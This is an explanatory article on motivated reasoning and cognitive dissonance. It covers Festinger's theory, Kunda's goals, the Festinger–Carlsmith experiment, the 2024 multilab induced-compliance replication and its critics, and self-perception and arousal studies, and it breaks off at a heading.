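# Motivated reasoning and cognitive dissonance: how people come to believe what suits them

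## What motivated reasoning and cognitive dissonance are

Motivated reasoning and cognitive dissonance are ideas from social psychology about how people come to believe what suits them. In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a particular conclusion shapes how a person searches for and weighs evidence. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that, according to the theory, arises when one thing a person knows or believes implies the opposite of another. People often ease it by changing a belief. The American psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of dissonance in 1957, and the main statement of motivated reasoning appeared in 1990.

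A woman who has smoked for twenty years and enjoys it reads an article that gives good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. She now knows both that she smokes and that smoking kills people, and the discomfort she feels at this conflict is dissonance. She would also like the article to be wrong, or at least not to apply to her. She engages in motivated reasoning when this wish leads her to check the article's weak points more carefully than she would if it were good news, remember an uncle who smoked until he was ninety, and end the day thinking the risk is smaller than she thought that morning.

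Smokers do hold beliefs of this kind. *Development of a simplified version of the smoking rationalization belief scale*, a study of Chinese male smokers, starts from a questionnaire listing 26 such beliefs. One is "A lot of non-smokers also get lung cancer," and another is that the government would have banned tobacco if it were really so harmful. *Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India* distinguishes functional beliefs, which play up the benefits of smoking, such as stress relief and better concentration, from risk-minimizing beliefs, which play down the harm. But a smoker's agreement with these beliefs doesn't show how he or she came to hold them. Some people may have thought smoking fairly safe to begin with and kept smoking for that reason.

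Rationalisation is coming up with reasons for something one already believes or has done, and accepting them as one's own even though they did not cause the belief or act. Ernest Jones, a British physician and follower of Sigmund Freud, gave the word this sense in a talk to the first psychoanalytic congress, at Salzburg in 1908. In *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, Freud (1929) credited the talk with supplying "an indispensable term".

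Jones reprinted the talk in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (1913). He argued that people feel obliged to give a connected and logical account of themselves, and that when they have acted for some other reason, they supply "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". One of his examples is a man who grows up among Baptists and decides, as a rational adult, to examine the case for the Baptist faith. He finds it overwhelming, and takes offence if anyone suggests that he believes it because his father did. A man from a Catholic family hears the same arguments and rejects them with scorn. Jones thought that upbringing had changed how good an argument needed to look before each man would accept it. He offered examples but no experiments, and his explanation relied on Freud's theory of the unconscious. The smoking researchers use his word, "rationalisation", without that theory.

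### Festinger's account of dissonance

A cognition, the basic unit of Festinger's theory, is any piece of knowledge or opinion about the world, oneself or one's behaviour. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues call cognitions "bits of knowledge" in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Opinions count as knowledge because, as Festinger pointed out, people only hold opinions they think are correct. "I smoke" and "smoking causes cancer" are both cognitions.

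Two cognitions may be unrelated. If they are related, they are consonant when one follows from the other, and dissonant when, considering only those two, the opposite of one follows from the other. "Follows" is looser here than in logic. In Festinger's example, a person feels afraid while knowing that only friends are nearby. This is logically possible, but one would not expect someone who knows that to be afraid. Festinger accepted that expectations differ between cultures and people, so a pair of cognitions may be dissonant for one person and not for another.

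Almost everything people do has something to be said against it, so Festinger thought some dissonance was the normal state of affairs. What matters is how much. He proposed that it grows with the share of relevant cognitions that conflict with the one in question, counting each by its importance. If D is the total weight of the conflicting cognitions and C the total weight of the supporting ones, then

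dissonance = D / (D + C)

*A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone with strong objections to the meat industry who eats pork chops at a family dinner. Eating the meal serves their wish for a pleasant evening but conflicts with their convictions, and how uncomfortable they feel depends on which they care about more.

Suppose the smoker's conflicting cognitions (the cancer evidence, her morning cough) have a weight of 8, and her supporting ones (cigarettes calm her, she likes the taste) a weight of 4. Her dissonance is 8/12, or 0.67. The formula implies several ways to bring it down:

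- She can quit. There is then no smoking for the cancer evidence to conflict with, and her dissonance about smoking falls to 0.
- She can change a conflicting belief, for instance by deciding that the cancer studies are badly done. If this halves the conflicting weight to 4, she gets 4/8, or 0.50.
- She can keep the belief and care less about it, perhaps by telling herself that a long life is overrated. Halving the importance has the same effect as halving the belief: 0.50.
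- She can add a supporting belief, such as that cigarettes keep her weight down. If it has a weight of 4, she gets 8/16, again 0.50.
- She can add a belief that reconciles the other two. *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance* recounts Festinger's case of a smoker who finds out all about deaths in car accidents, beside which the risk from cigarettes looks modest.

Festinger also expected people to avoid information that would increase their dissonance and to seek out others who agree with them. When all the members of a group feel the same dissonance, they can immediately give each other that agreement, as happened in a doomsday group that he and two colleagues studied.

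Adding reasons has diminishing returns. Our smoker reduced her dissonance from 0.67 to 0.50 with 4 units of new support, but she would need another 16 to reach 0.25, and no amount of support would bring it to zero. Quitting removes the dissonance about smoking, but the pleasures that used to support her habit now count against her abstinence, so as a non-smoker she has a dissonance of 4/12, or 0.33. This is still lower than the original 0.67, and under the formula, reversal reduces dissonance whenever more than half the weight lies against what one is doing. Festinger likewise thought that people would escape dissonance by reversing a decision only when more than half of the relevant cognitions counted against it.

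Festinger's theory offers an explanation for why a smoker who knows the health risks might not quit. He argued that some cognitions resist change more than others, and that the least resistant one changes. It is hard for her to believe that she doesn't smoke while holding a cigarette, so the cognition "I smoke" is as hard to change as the smoking itself. Beliefs about medical statistics are easier to change, so Festinger predicted that people will often change their beliefs to fit their behaviour.

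The arithmetic is only an illustration. As Festinger acknowledged, nobody can list all of a person's relevant cognitions, let alone weigh them. He could predict that more support would reduce dissonance, but not by how much. The ratio also leaves out the overall importance of the matter. Weights of 80 and 40 give the same 0.67 as weights of 8 and 4, although Festinger held that important decisions produce more dissonance than trivial ones.

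### Wanting an answer and wanting the right answer

Dissonance theory describes a pressure on belief, whereas research on motivated reasoning starts from what a person wants their thinking to achieve. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two such aims. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. The smoker's doctor, reading the same article to decide what to tell patients, has mainly an accuracy goal.

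Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive. Typically they tell participants that they will have to justify their judgements to someone. Philip Tetlock did this in the 1980s with a simulated murder trial. People usually give too much weight to the evidence they hear first, but participants did so less if they were told before hearing the evidence that they would have to defend their verdict. Telling them after the evidence, just before the verdict, had no effect, which suggests that the goal changes how people take in evidence and not merely how cautious they sound at the end.

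Wanting to be accurate does not always make people more accurate. In a later experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants who expected to have to justify their predictions let useless information about a person water down those predictions more than other participants did. Thinking harder had made their predictions worse. Kunda concluded that wanting to be right helps only if people have a better method available and recognise it as better.

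In Kunda's view, people with directional goals still cannot believe whatever they like. They need a case that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer, and they build it by searching their memory in a biased way.

The two goals can also operate together. In a 1976 experiment by Ellen Berscheid and colleagues, participants watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, as people who want an accurate impression would. They also liked the person more and rated their personality more favourably, and the extra attention did not explain why. Kunda thinks the participants wanted to know what their date was like and also wanted the date to be nice. If so, people can think carefully about someone and still be biased.

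### Where the two ideas meet and where they part

Dissonance is one source of directional goals. Before the smoker read the article, she may have had no particular wish about cancer research. The conflict between the article and her habit makes her want to conclude that the risk is small. Biased search, in turn, is one way to relieve dissonance. When she looks for flaws in the study, she is trying to lower D, and when she remembers her uncle, she is trying to raise C.

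Kunda pointed out that every directional effect she reviewed could be described as dissonance in Festinger's terms, but she thought this added little. In the dating study, for example, the clash would be between "I want this person to be nice" and "the evidence implies otherwise". By 1990 many researchers had come to think that inconsistency alone was not enough to change people's attitudes in the standard experiments, and that participants changed theirs because they worried they had acted foolishly. Wanting not to be a fool is a directional goal, so on her view the goal explains the change. She also complained that dissonance researchers had worked out in detail when dissonance arises but had said very little about how the belief then changes.

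A simpler reason to keep the ideas apart is that a wish can exist without any inconsistency. Someone about to meet a new colleague can hope the colleague is pleasant while knowing nothing that suggests otherwise, and that hope may still affect their first impression. Festinger's theory does not apply here until a contrary fact turns up. He expected people who had not yet made a decision to look at information fairly impartially, and to become selective only once they had committed themselves. On Kunda's account, however, people can be biased from the start.

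People can also reduce dissonance without motivated reasoning. A smoker who reads the article, feels terrible and quits has reduced her dissonance without misjudging any evidence.

### Tools for reading the experiments

To say that somebody's reasoning is biased, one needs a standard for unbiased reasoning. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability that new evidence warrants. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

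new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Say the smoker's prior, the probability she starts with, is 0.20 that her cough means lung disease. A scan then shows a mark that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. This raises her odds of having the disease from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 0.43. If she treats the mark as only 1.5 times as common in people with the disease, she ends up at 0.27. If she would have given a reassuring scan its full weight, her updating is asymmetric, which is the pattern many studies of motivated reasoning look for.

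Two people can apply the rule correctly and still disagree. A second patient with a prior of 0.50 sees the same mark and moves to 0.75. So disagreement after seeing the same evidence, including that between Jones's Baptist and Catholic, does not by itself show that a wish is at work. The influence of a wish is even harder to detect when people disagree about how reliable a source is, because a person who honestly distrusts a scanner should use a smaller likelihood ratio.

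Effect size, written d, measures how big the difference between two groups is. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If two groups' average ratings of a task are 5.5 and 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.25. If scores are bell-shaped, the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group when d is 0.2, about 69% when d is 0.5, and about 79% when d is 0.8.

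Small samples give unreliable estimates of d. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty. If the true effect is 0.2 and a researcher tests 20 people in each group, the observed d must be at least about 0.64 to count as significant, which happens only about one time in ten. A significant result published from such a study therefore reports an effect at least three times the true one. With 400 people in each group, the same effect reaches significance about four times in five, and the estimate is much closer to the true effect.

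Flexibility in the analysis makes this worse. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes, none of which has a real effect, has about a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result. If only that result is published, readers will probably mistake it for a real effect. Buttlar and colleagues suggest small samples and selective reporting as possible reasons why classic dissonance experiments overstated the role of free choice.

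A registered report is meant to prevent this. Reviewers judge the methods and planned analysis before anyone collects data, so the researcher cannot pick the analysis after seeing which one worked. In the version for replications, several laboratories agree on one procedure in advance and run it with the same script and materials. Registration does not make a badly designed experiment informative, but it gives a null result as much weight as a positive one.

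## Changing one's view after acting against it

Festinger predicted that people will change their beliefs to fit their behaviour. Psychologists usually test this with induced compliance, in which they get people to say or write something against their own view and then measure that view. Much of the evidence for dissonance theory came from experiments of this type. The largest of them, in 2024, found that arguing against one's view changes it a little. Feeling free to refuse made no difference, though researchers had long thought it essential.

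### One dollar or twenty

Suppose a student finds a task boring but tells someone it was fun. His opinion of the task conflicts with what he said, so it counts towards D in Festinger's formula. Whatever gave him a reason to say it, such as money, counts towards C. If his opinion has a weight of 6 and he received a small payment with a weight of 2, his dissonance is 6/8, or 0.75. If he received a large payment with a weight of 12, his dissonance is 6/18, or 0.33. He therefore has more dissonance to get rid of when he is paid less. He can't change what he said, but he can decide that the task was fairly enjoyable. Festinger predicted that opinions would change most when the reward was only just big enough to get people to speak.

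Reinforcement theory, influential at the time, implied the opposite. If people come to favour whatever earns them a reward, a larger reward should change their opinion more. The psychologist Herbert Kelman expected this in 1953 when he offered people rewards for making statements they disagreed with, but he found that the larger reward led to less change. However, the larger reward had also induced more people to make the statement, so the groups were no longer comparable. Those who made it for the smaller reward may have partly agreed with it already.

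Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, needed nearly every participant to comply. They recruited 71 male students at Stanford University who had to take part in experiments for their introductory psychology course. Each student spent half an hour using one hand to fill a tray with twelve spools, empty it and fill it again, then another half hour repeatedly giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn each. The experimenter sat nearby with a stopwatch and took notes so that the student would think this was the whole experiment.

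The experimenter then explained, falsely, that the study compared people who came in knowing nothing with people who had first heard from a hired student that the tasks were fun. The twenty students in the control group then waited a few minutes and went on to an interview. The experimenter, acting hesitant and embarrassed, told the others that the hired student had just phoned to say he couldn't come, and that the next participant was already waiting. The experimenter asked each of them to fill in, and to be on call in case it happened again, offering some students one dollar and others twenty, which would be more than $200 today.

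The next participant was really an undergraduate working for the experimenters. When each student told her that the tasks were enjoyable, she said that a friend had done the experiment and found it boring. Most students insisted that it was very interesting. The experimenters recorded the conversations with a hidden tape recorder.

Finally, an interviewer who didn't know which group the student was in asked what he thought of the experiment. Weeks earlier, the course instructor had told the class that the department was interviewing people to improve its experiments, so the questions seemed unrelated to the lie. On a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting), the control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average, the $20 group −0.05 and the $1 group 1.35.

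The $1 group differed significantly from both other groups, and the $20 group did not differ significantly from the control group. The reported statistics imply a d of about 0.7 between the two paid groups, just above the 0.64 needed for significance with 20 people per group. The result is compatible with a true effect from under 0.1 to about 1.3.

The other interview questions gave weaker support. The $1 group was the most willing to take part in a similar experiment, but individual answers varied so much that the differences between groups were not significant. It also rated the study's scientific value a little higher, which would be another way to justify the lie. The groups hardly differed in how much they said they had learned, and those answers could not have justified the lie.

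Festinger and Carlsmith also tested whether the $1 students had talked themselves into liking the tasks by trying harder to persuade the young woman. In the 1950s Irving Janis and Bert King had shown that people who improvise a speech against their own opinion change that opinion more than people who only read or hear such a speech, perhaps because they come up with new arguments and convince themselves. Two raters who did not know how much each student had been paid scored transcripts of the conversations for enthusiasm, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so extra effort in the $1 group cannot account for the result.

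### The students who dropped out of the results

Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of the 71 students, leaving the three groups of 20. Five suspected that the payment was the real point of the study. Three refused the job. Two told the young woman that they had been hired to call a boring experiment fun, and one asked for her phone number so that he could explain things later. Seven of the 11 were in the $1 group, which started with 27 students, and four were in the $20 group, which started with 24.

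In a long 1964 critique of dissonance research, Natalia and Alphonse Chapanis objected to leaving participants out like this. The people left out are not a random sample. A student who can't bring himself to tell the lie, or who confesses to it, probably disliked the tasks or the lying more than most, so leaving him out makes the $1 group look more contented than it was.

We don't know how much this mattered, because Festinger and Carlsmith did not publish these students' ratings, although they took them through the whole experiment. Suppose all eleven had rated the tasks as the control group did, at −0.45. The $1 average would then have been 0.88 instead of 1.35, and the $20 average −0.12. The gap between the groups would have shrunk from 1.40 to 1.00, still in the direction Festinger predicted but probably not statistically significant.

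The problem grew when researchers began asking participants to write essays instead of telling lies. They commonly excluded anyone who refused to write or who included an argument for their own side, which could remove around a fifth of the participants assigned to argue against their view.

### From payment to choice

Payment is an awkward way to vary a person's reasons for doing something, because someone who gets twenty dollars for a two-minute favour may become suspicious. Critics proposed several explanations other than dissonance for why a large payment changes people's views less than a small one. Jack Brehm and Arthur Cohen argued in a 1962 book that a person feels dissonance about an act only if he thinks he could have refused.

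Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones tested choice and payment together in 1967. When students felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own view, a small payment changed their opinion more than a large one. When they had no choice, the large payment changed it more, as reinforcement theory would suggest. Each group had only about ten people, but the study was influential, and later researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and varied only the choice.

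In the version that became standard, students who oppose, for instance, a rise in tuition fees write arguments in favour of it. The experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to refuse, and simply tells the other half to start. The instruction gives the second group a reason for writing, as the twenty dollars did. The students reminded of their choice lack that reason, so they should change their view more.

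Dissonance theorists relied heavily on this comparison when they defended the theory against other explanations. All the students write the same kind of essay, so they all have the same opportunity to persuade themselves with their own arguments. If those who feel they chose to write it change their views more, something besides the arguments must contribute.

### The 2024 replication

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this effect with far more people than anyone had before. The essay experiment has no standard version, so they started from one that Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published in 1983.

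Croyle and Cooper recruited 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten wrote in favour of the ban after a reminder that they could refuse, ten wrote in favour of it on instruction, and ten freely wrote against it. The students who freely argued for the ban changed their opinion more than the other twenty. Vaidis and colleagues calculated an effect size (d) of 2.40, which would mean that the average student in that group changed their opinion more than about 99% of the others. Social psychologists typically find effects of 0.43 or less.

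Averages over many studies were lower but still substantial. In 2011, Jared Kenworthy and colleagues pooled earlier induced-compliance experiments and found an average d of 0.81, larger than for the other dissonance designs they examined. Kim and colleagues found 0.51 in a similar analysis in 2014.

The replication was a registered report, for which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. At least a week before the experiment, students in 37 of the laboratories rated several possible university policies on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). All but two laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the policy for the experiment. Bergen used harder exams, and Tehran used classes at six in the morning.

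In the laboratory, each student did an unrelated task on a computer and then read that the university was considering a substantial rise in fees. A committee collecting arguments on both sides already had enough against the rise and now needed some in favour. The student then called the experimenter over. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told the student to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely voluntary, asked for the student's agreement, and gave them a form to sign. Students in both groups then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

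A third, neutral group had the same choice but wrote about other matters that a future committee should look into. Croyle and Cooper's comparison group had defended their own view. Vaidis and colleagues avoided that design because defending a view can strengthen it, which would have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

They excluded 902 students, most of whom would not be at the same university the following year or had guessed what the study was about. They also dropped one laboratory, where more than half of the remaining students had refused to write the essay. This left 3,822 people for the main comparison. They kept people who had ignored the essay instructions, to avoid the bias that the Chapanises had complained about. The sample gave them a 95% chance of detecting every predicted difference, even if the effect of choice was as small as 0.20.

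| Average rating | High choice, against own view | Low choice, against own view | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
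| Conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

After the essay, students in the high-choice group were no more favourable to the policy than those in the low-choice group (d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). At the upper end of that interval, choice would have moved opinion by less than a tenth of a point on the 9-point scale. The result was the same when Vaidis and colleagues instead measured the change since the first survey or averaged four questions about the policy. The results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

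Writing against their own view made students more favourable to the policy. The high-choice group ended up about half a point above the neutral group (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). This difference was too consistent to put down to chance, but the students remained firmly opposed to higher fees. The neutral group also became about half a point more favourable between the two surveys without having argued for the policy, so only about half of the one-point change in the other groups can be due to what they wrote.

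Leaving people out can also tilt a result. Vaidis and colleagues repeated the analysis without students who had refused to write or had not followed the instructions. This removed 11% of the high-choice group but only 6% of the low-choice group, as one would expect if students who feel free are more willing to disobey. The high-choice group went from 0.06 points behind the low-choice group to 0.03 points ahead. This tiny shift in the theory's favour came purely from the exclusions. Older studies with ten or fifteen people in a group were much less protected against such shifts.

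The students' feelings fit dissonance theory only in part. Those who had argued against their own view reported more discomfort (d = 0.22) and more inner conflict (d = 0.58) than the neutral group. But when the analysis controlled for these feelings, the difference in opinion between the groups grew, from 0.46 points to 0.51 with discomfort and 0.63 with conflict. It should have shrunk if the feelings had caused the change of opinion. Within the high-choice group, the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards. They may have been the ones who objected to it most strongly. Or, because the questions about feelings came after the question about fees, students who had come to favour the policy may have remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to separate these possibilities.

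In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the effect of the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. The effect is consistent with Festinger's claim that inconsistency is enough to produce change. But unlike the neutral group, the other participants spent five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, and they may have persuaded themselves. The effect of choice was supposed to rule that out, and without it the essay result is much weaker evidence for dissonance.

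### Whether the low-choice students felt free

The main objection to the replication is that its low-choice group had too much choice. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out in a 2024 commentary that these students rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, higher than participants did in the earlier studies the two examined. If the low-choice students also felt they had chosen to write the essay, they would have felt dissonance too, and one would expect both groups to change their views equally.

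One good reason this might happen now and not in 1967 is that today's consent forms stress that people can withdraw at any time, so a student in a low-choice group has usually just read that taking part is voluntary. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, also suspected that the old procedure no longer works as it did, and mentioned the everyday experience of "choosing" to accept browser cookies to get on with something else.

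The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They found 61 earlier studies that reported how free participants had felt, and agreed that their own low-choice group had felt relatively free compared with those in the earlier studies. But in nine of those studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers who ran them still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. Dissonance researchers have also never agreed on whether dissonance grows steadily with perceived choice or begins only above a certain level.

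On either view, the objection explains less than it seems to. The reminder raised the students' sense of freedom by two points on a 9-point scale (d = 0.77). If dissonance grows steadily with perceived choice, a difference of that size should have produced some difference in opinion. If it switches on at a certain level, more of the high-choice students should have been above that level, wherever it was. The weak manipulation could have diluted a real effect, but only a small effect would have disappeared in a sample this large. The objection would be stronger if dissonance had already switched on for nearly everyone in both groups, but many low-choice students rated their freedom near the bottom of the scale.

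Pauer and colleagues instead reanalysed the data by how free each student said they had felt, regardless of group. Among students who had argued against their own view, only those who reported a lot of freedom moved towards the position they had defended. In a separate commentary, David Lishner also found that students who felt freer had changed more. Dissonance theory predicts both findings, which suggest that a person's own sense of choice may matter even if the experimenter's reminder does not.

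The weakness of these reanalyses is that the reminder was assigned at random but students' sense of freedom was not. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong views on fees would both resist changing them and resent having to write the essay, which would link feeling less free with little change even if choice had no effect. The students also rated their freedom after giving their opinion, so some who had come to favour higher fees may have looked back on the essay as more voluntary. In the neutral group, students who felt freer became less favourable to the policy, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

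A randomised experiment with a group that really felt unable to refuse would be more informative, but it is hard to run with volunteers who have the right to leave. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, instead uses evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription.

Choice could also matter more in some cultures than in others. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes to reanalyse the replication data to test this. It predicts that freely chosen behaviour will change attitudes more in individualistic countries and among people who see themselves as independent of others.

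### Other evidence for and against an effect of choice

In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a *Psychology Today* post that QOSHE reproduced, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones ask why anyone would try to replicate Croyle and Cooper's 1983 study. The predicted change of attitude appeared in only one of the paper's two experiments. The Harmon-Joneses infer that something in the original procedure made the effect unreliable. They also suggest that researchers who expect to find no effect can unintentionally produce that result.

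The first point is fair, and the replication team did not address it in their reply. But it also counts against the older literature, in which other researchers cited a paper with one success and one failure as support for the theory. The second point is harder to reconcile with the results. The reminder about choice worked as intended, the essay changed opinions, and several of the laboratories had run successful dissonance experiments before. The experimenters did know which students had a choice, though, so the study can't rule out that they influenced the results.

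In their 2024 commentary, the Harmon-Joneses had proposed several more specific reasons for the failure. Students and experimenters wore masks because of the pandemic, and students might have blamed their unease on the masks. One experimenter in a training video seemed nervous. The essays may have been too long, and the unrelated task at the start might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the masks should then also have wiped out the difference between the essay groups, which they didn't, and that nobody would call five minutes of writing a long essay. They also argue that people are nearly always busy with something before they act, so if a few minutes of an unrelated task were enough to prevent dissonance, we would hardly ever see it in daily life.

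The Harmon-Joneses also cite a 2025 study in *PNAS* by Steven Lehr and colleagues, including Eddie Harmon-Jones, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when the prompt had offered it a choice of which essay to write. The Harmon-Joneses think this may be the best proof that humans show the effect, because the model must have got the tendency from human writing. But that writing includes decades of textbooks that describe the effect of choice as a fact, and a model could reproduce the pattern from those descriptions even if people don't behave that way. A language model also tends to continue a conversation consistently with what it already contains, so a glowing essay makes a favourable rating more likely without any discomfort. The study shows the pattern in a 2024 model, which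 is poor evidence about people when thousands of students have taken the test directly.

The human evidence from before 2024 is extensive, and the Harmon-Joneses are right that critics of dissonance theory often pass over it. They count thousands of experiments on dissonance in general. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 published studies of the effect of choice on essay writers. A study needs 86 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, but the median study had 13.5 in each group and the largest had 70. None of the 104 had a preregistered plan, and only two had made their data public. The Chapanises had complained in 1964 that studies in this area were rarely "adequately designed and analyzed", and Sleegers and colleagues got the same impression sixty years later.

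Samples this small could explain why the earlier averages were so high. With 13 or 14 people in each group, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.8, almost exactly the average Kenworthy and colleagues found in 2011. If the true effect were 0.51, the figure from 2014, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Published results that were mostly significant would then imply many unpublished failures or a good deal of flexibility in the analysis.

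Sleegers and colleagues tested only one way of producing dissonance, so they do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, but they do think it predicted an effect in their study. They argue that if the effect depends on particular conditions, dissonance researchers should specify those conditions in advance, because a theory can't be tested if every failure can be explained afterwards.

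## Why the view changes: discomfort, self-image and rival explanations

Festinger thought people move towards a position they have argued for because doing so relieves their discomfort. Other psychologists think people infer their opinions from their own behaviour, or are convinced by their own arguments. Even researchers who agree with Festinger about the discomfort disagree about its cause. Most of the experiments meant to settle these questions had fewer than twenty people in each group.

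### Working out an opinion from one's own behaviour

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often don't know their own opinions very well, so when asked for one, they work it out from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may think he must, since he is always eating it.

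A student in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment has told a young woman that the boring tasks were fun. When the interviewer asks what he thought of them, his feelings about turning pegs are too vague to give a clear answer, so he considers his behaviour as an outsider would. If he was paid twenty dollars, the money explains why he praised the tasks. If he was paid one dollar, it doesn't, and he concludes that he must have enjoyed them a bit. He is forming an opinion as he answers, rather than giving up an old one to escape an unpleasant feeling.

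Bem tested whether outsiders would reason this way. He had 75 students listen to a recording about a man who had done the boring tasks. Some also heard that he had accepted one dollar or twenty to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. The students then guessed how he would rate the tasks from −5 to +5. The average guess was −1.56 when they heard of no payment, 0.52 for one dollar and −1.96 for twenty. These guesses were lower than the original students' ratings, but again only the one-dollar man seemed to like the tasks. The people guessing had no dissonance to reduce.

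Critics replied that the student knew he had just spent an hour being bored, and the observers didn't. In 1970 Bem and Keith McConnell asked students who had written against their own view what they had thought before the experiment. The students tended to remember their earlier view as the same as their current one. This fits Bem's explanation, because an opinion that people can't recall is unlikely to be causing them a conflict. But people who had changed their view to escape discomfort might also misremember their old one, since remembering it would bring the conflict back.

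Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude change and attitude attribution*, had observers watch a participant do a dull task and then insincerely praise it. The observers' guesses about his opinion largely followed the pattern of the participants' own ratings, but the observers thought participants who had been free to refuse had enjoyed the task least. Bem's theory implies the opposite, because praise is better evidence of a person's opinion when it is given freely.

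Bem did not accept that observers' wrong guesses counted against his theory, because the observers might not have had the same cues as the participant. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, thought dissonance theory had the same weakness. Two teams had recently made students more aware of their original view about student control of the curriculum. Dissonance theory seemed to predict that this would increase attitude change by making the conflict more obvious, while self-perception theory seemed to predict less change, because students who know their view do not need to infer it. One team's results favoured self-perception theory and the other's favoured dissonance theory.

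Greenwald argued that either theory could have made the opposite prediction. Dissonance theorists already held that some beliefs resist change, and a view that someone has just thought through might be one of them. For self-perception theory, he imagined a priest long known for opposing abortion carrying a placard in favour of it. An observer would infer a stronger conviction from the priest's placard than from someone else's. Similarly, a student who clearly remembers his old view might take his own essay against it as a sign of real conversion. Greenwald concluded that experiments measuring only opinions could not decide between the theories, but he thought dissonance theory might still be testable through dissonance's effects on the body.

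### Blaming a pill

Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, had already found a way to look for such an effect. They supposed that dissonance is a state of arousal, something like nervousness, and that people who feel it look for a cause. People who trace it to the essay they have just written can get rid of it by changing their opinion, but those who blame something else have no reason to. Self-perception theory doesn't involve arousal, so on that theory having something else to blame shouldn't matter.

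In one study, 77 male first-year students took a pill that they thought was part of a separate experiment. Some expected it to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and the rest expected no side effects. The pill did nothing. The students then wrote an essay arguing, against their own view, for banning inflammatory speakers from campus. Half of each group had a free choice about writing it and half had little choice.

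Among students who expected no side effects, those with a free choice supported the ban more, averaging about 9 on a 31-point scale against about 4.5 for those without one. Among students who expected to feel tense, both groups averaged about 3.5. Among students who expected the pill to relax them, the gap widened to about 13 against 5. Presumably these students noticed that they were tense despite the pill and decided that the essay must really have bothered them.

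In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves gave students real drugs. Students who took a mild sedative changed their opinions little after writing an essay, while a mild stimulant increased the change.

Other searches for arousal had mixed results. Arousal generally helps easy learning and hinders difficult learning. In 1967 Alan Waterman and Edward Katkin found that writing against one's view helped easy learning but did not hinder difficult learning. Five years later Michael Pallak and Thane Pittman found only the hindrance. In the second experiment of Croyle and Cooper's *Dissonance arousal*, electrodes on the skin recorded more bursts of sweating in students who freely argued against their own view than in others, but these students didn't change their opinions. Perhaps they attributed their arousal to the electrodes, as Zanna and Cooper's students had attributed theirs to the pill.

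A pill also has unpleasant associations that might affect how people interpret their feelings, so Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, gave people special goggles to blame for their feelings instead. They concluded that people change their opinions to reduce an unpleasant feeling, not simply because they are aroused.

Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed a compromise in 1977 that each theory is right within its own range. They argued that people who defend a position slightly more extreme than their own, but still acceptable to them, feel no discomfort and simply infer that they are more extreme than they thought, while people who defend a position they find unacceptable feel dissonance and try to reduce it. To test this, they told some students that the booth they were working in might make them tense. Being able to blame the booth prevented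 the change of opinion only when the position was unacceptable.

The compromise is plausible, but the evidence that self-perception works without discomfort rests on the finding that the booth made no difference to students arguing for an acceptable position. With eight students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Measuring the discomfort

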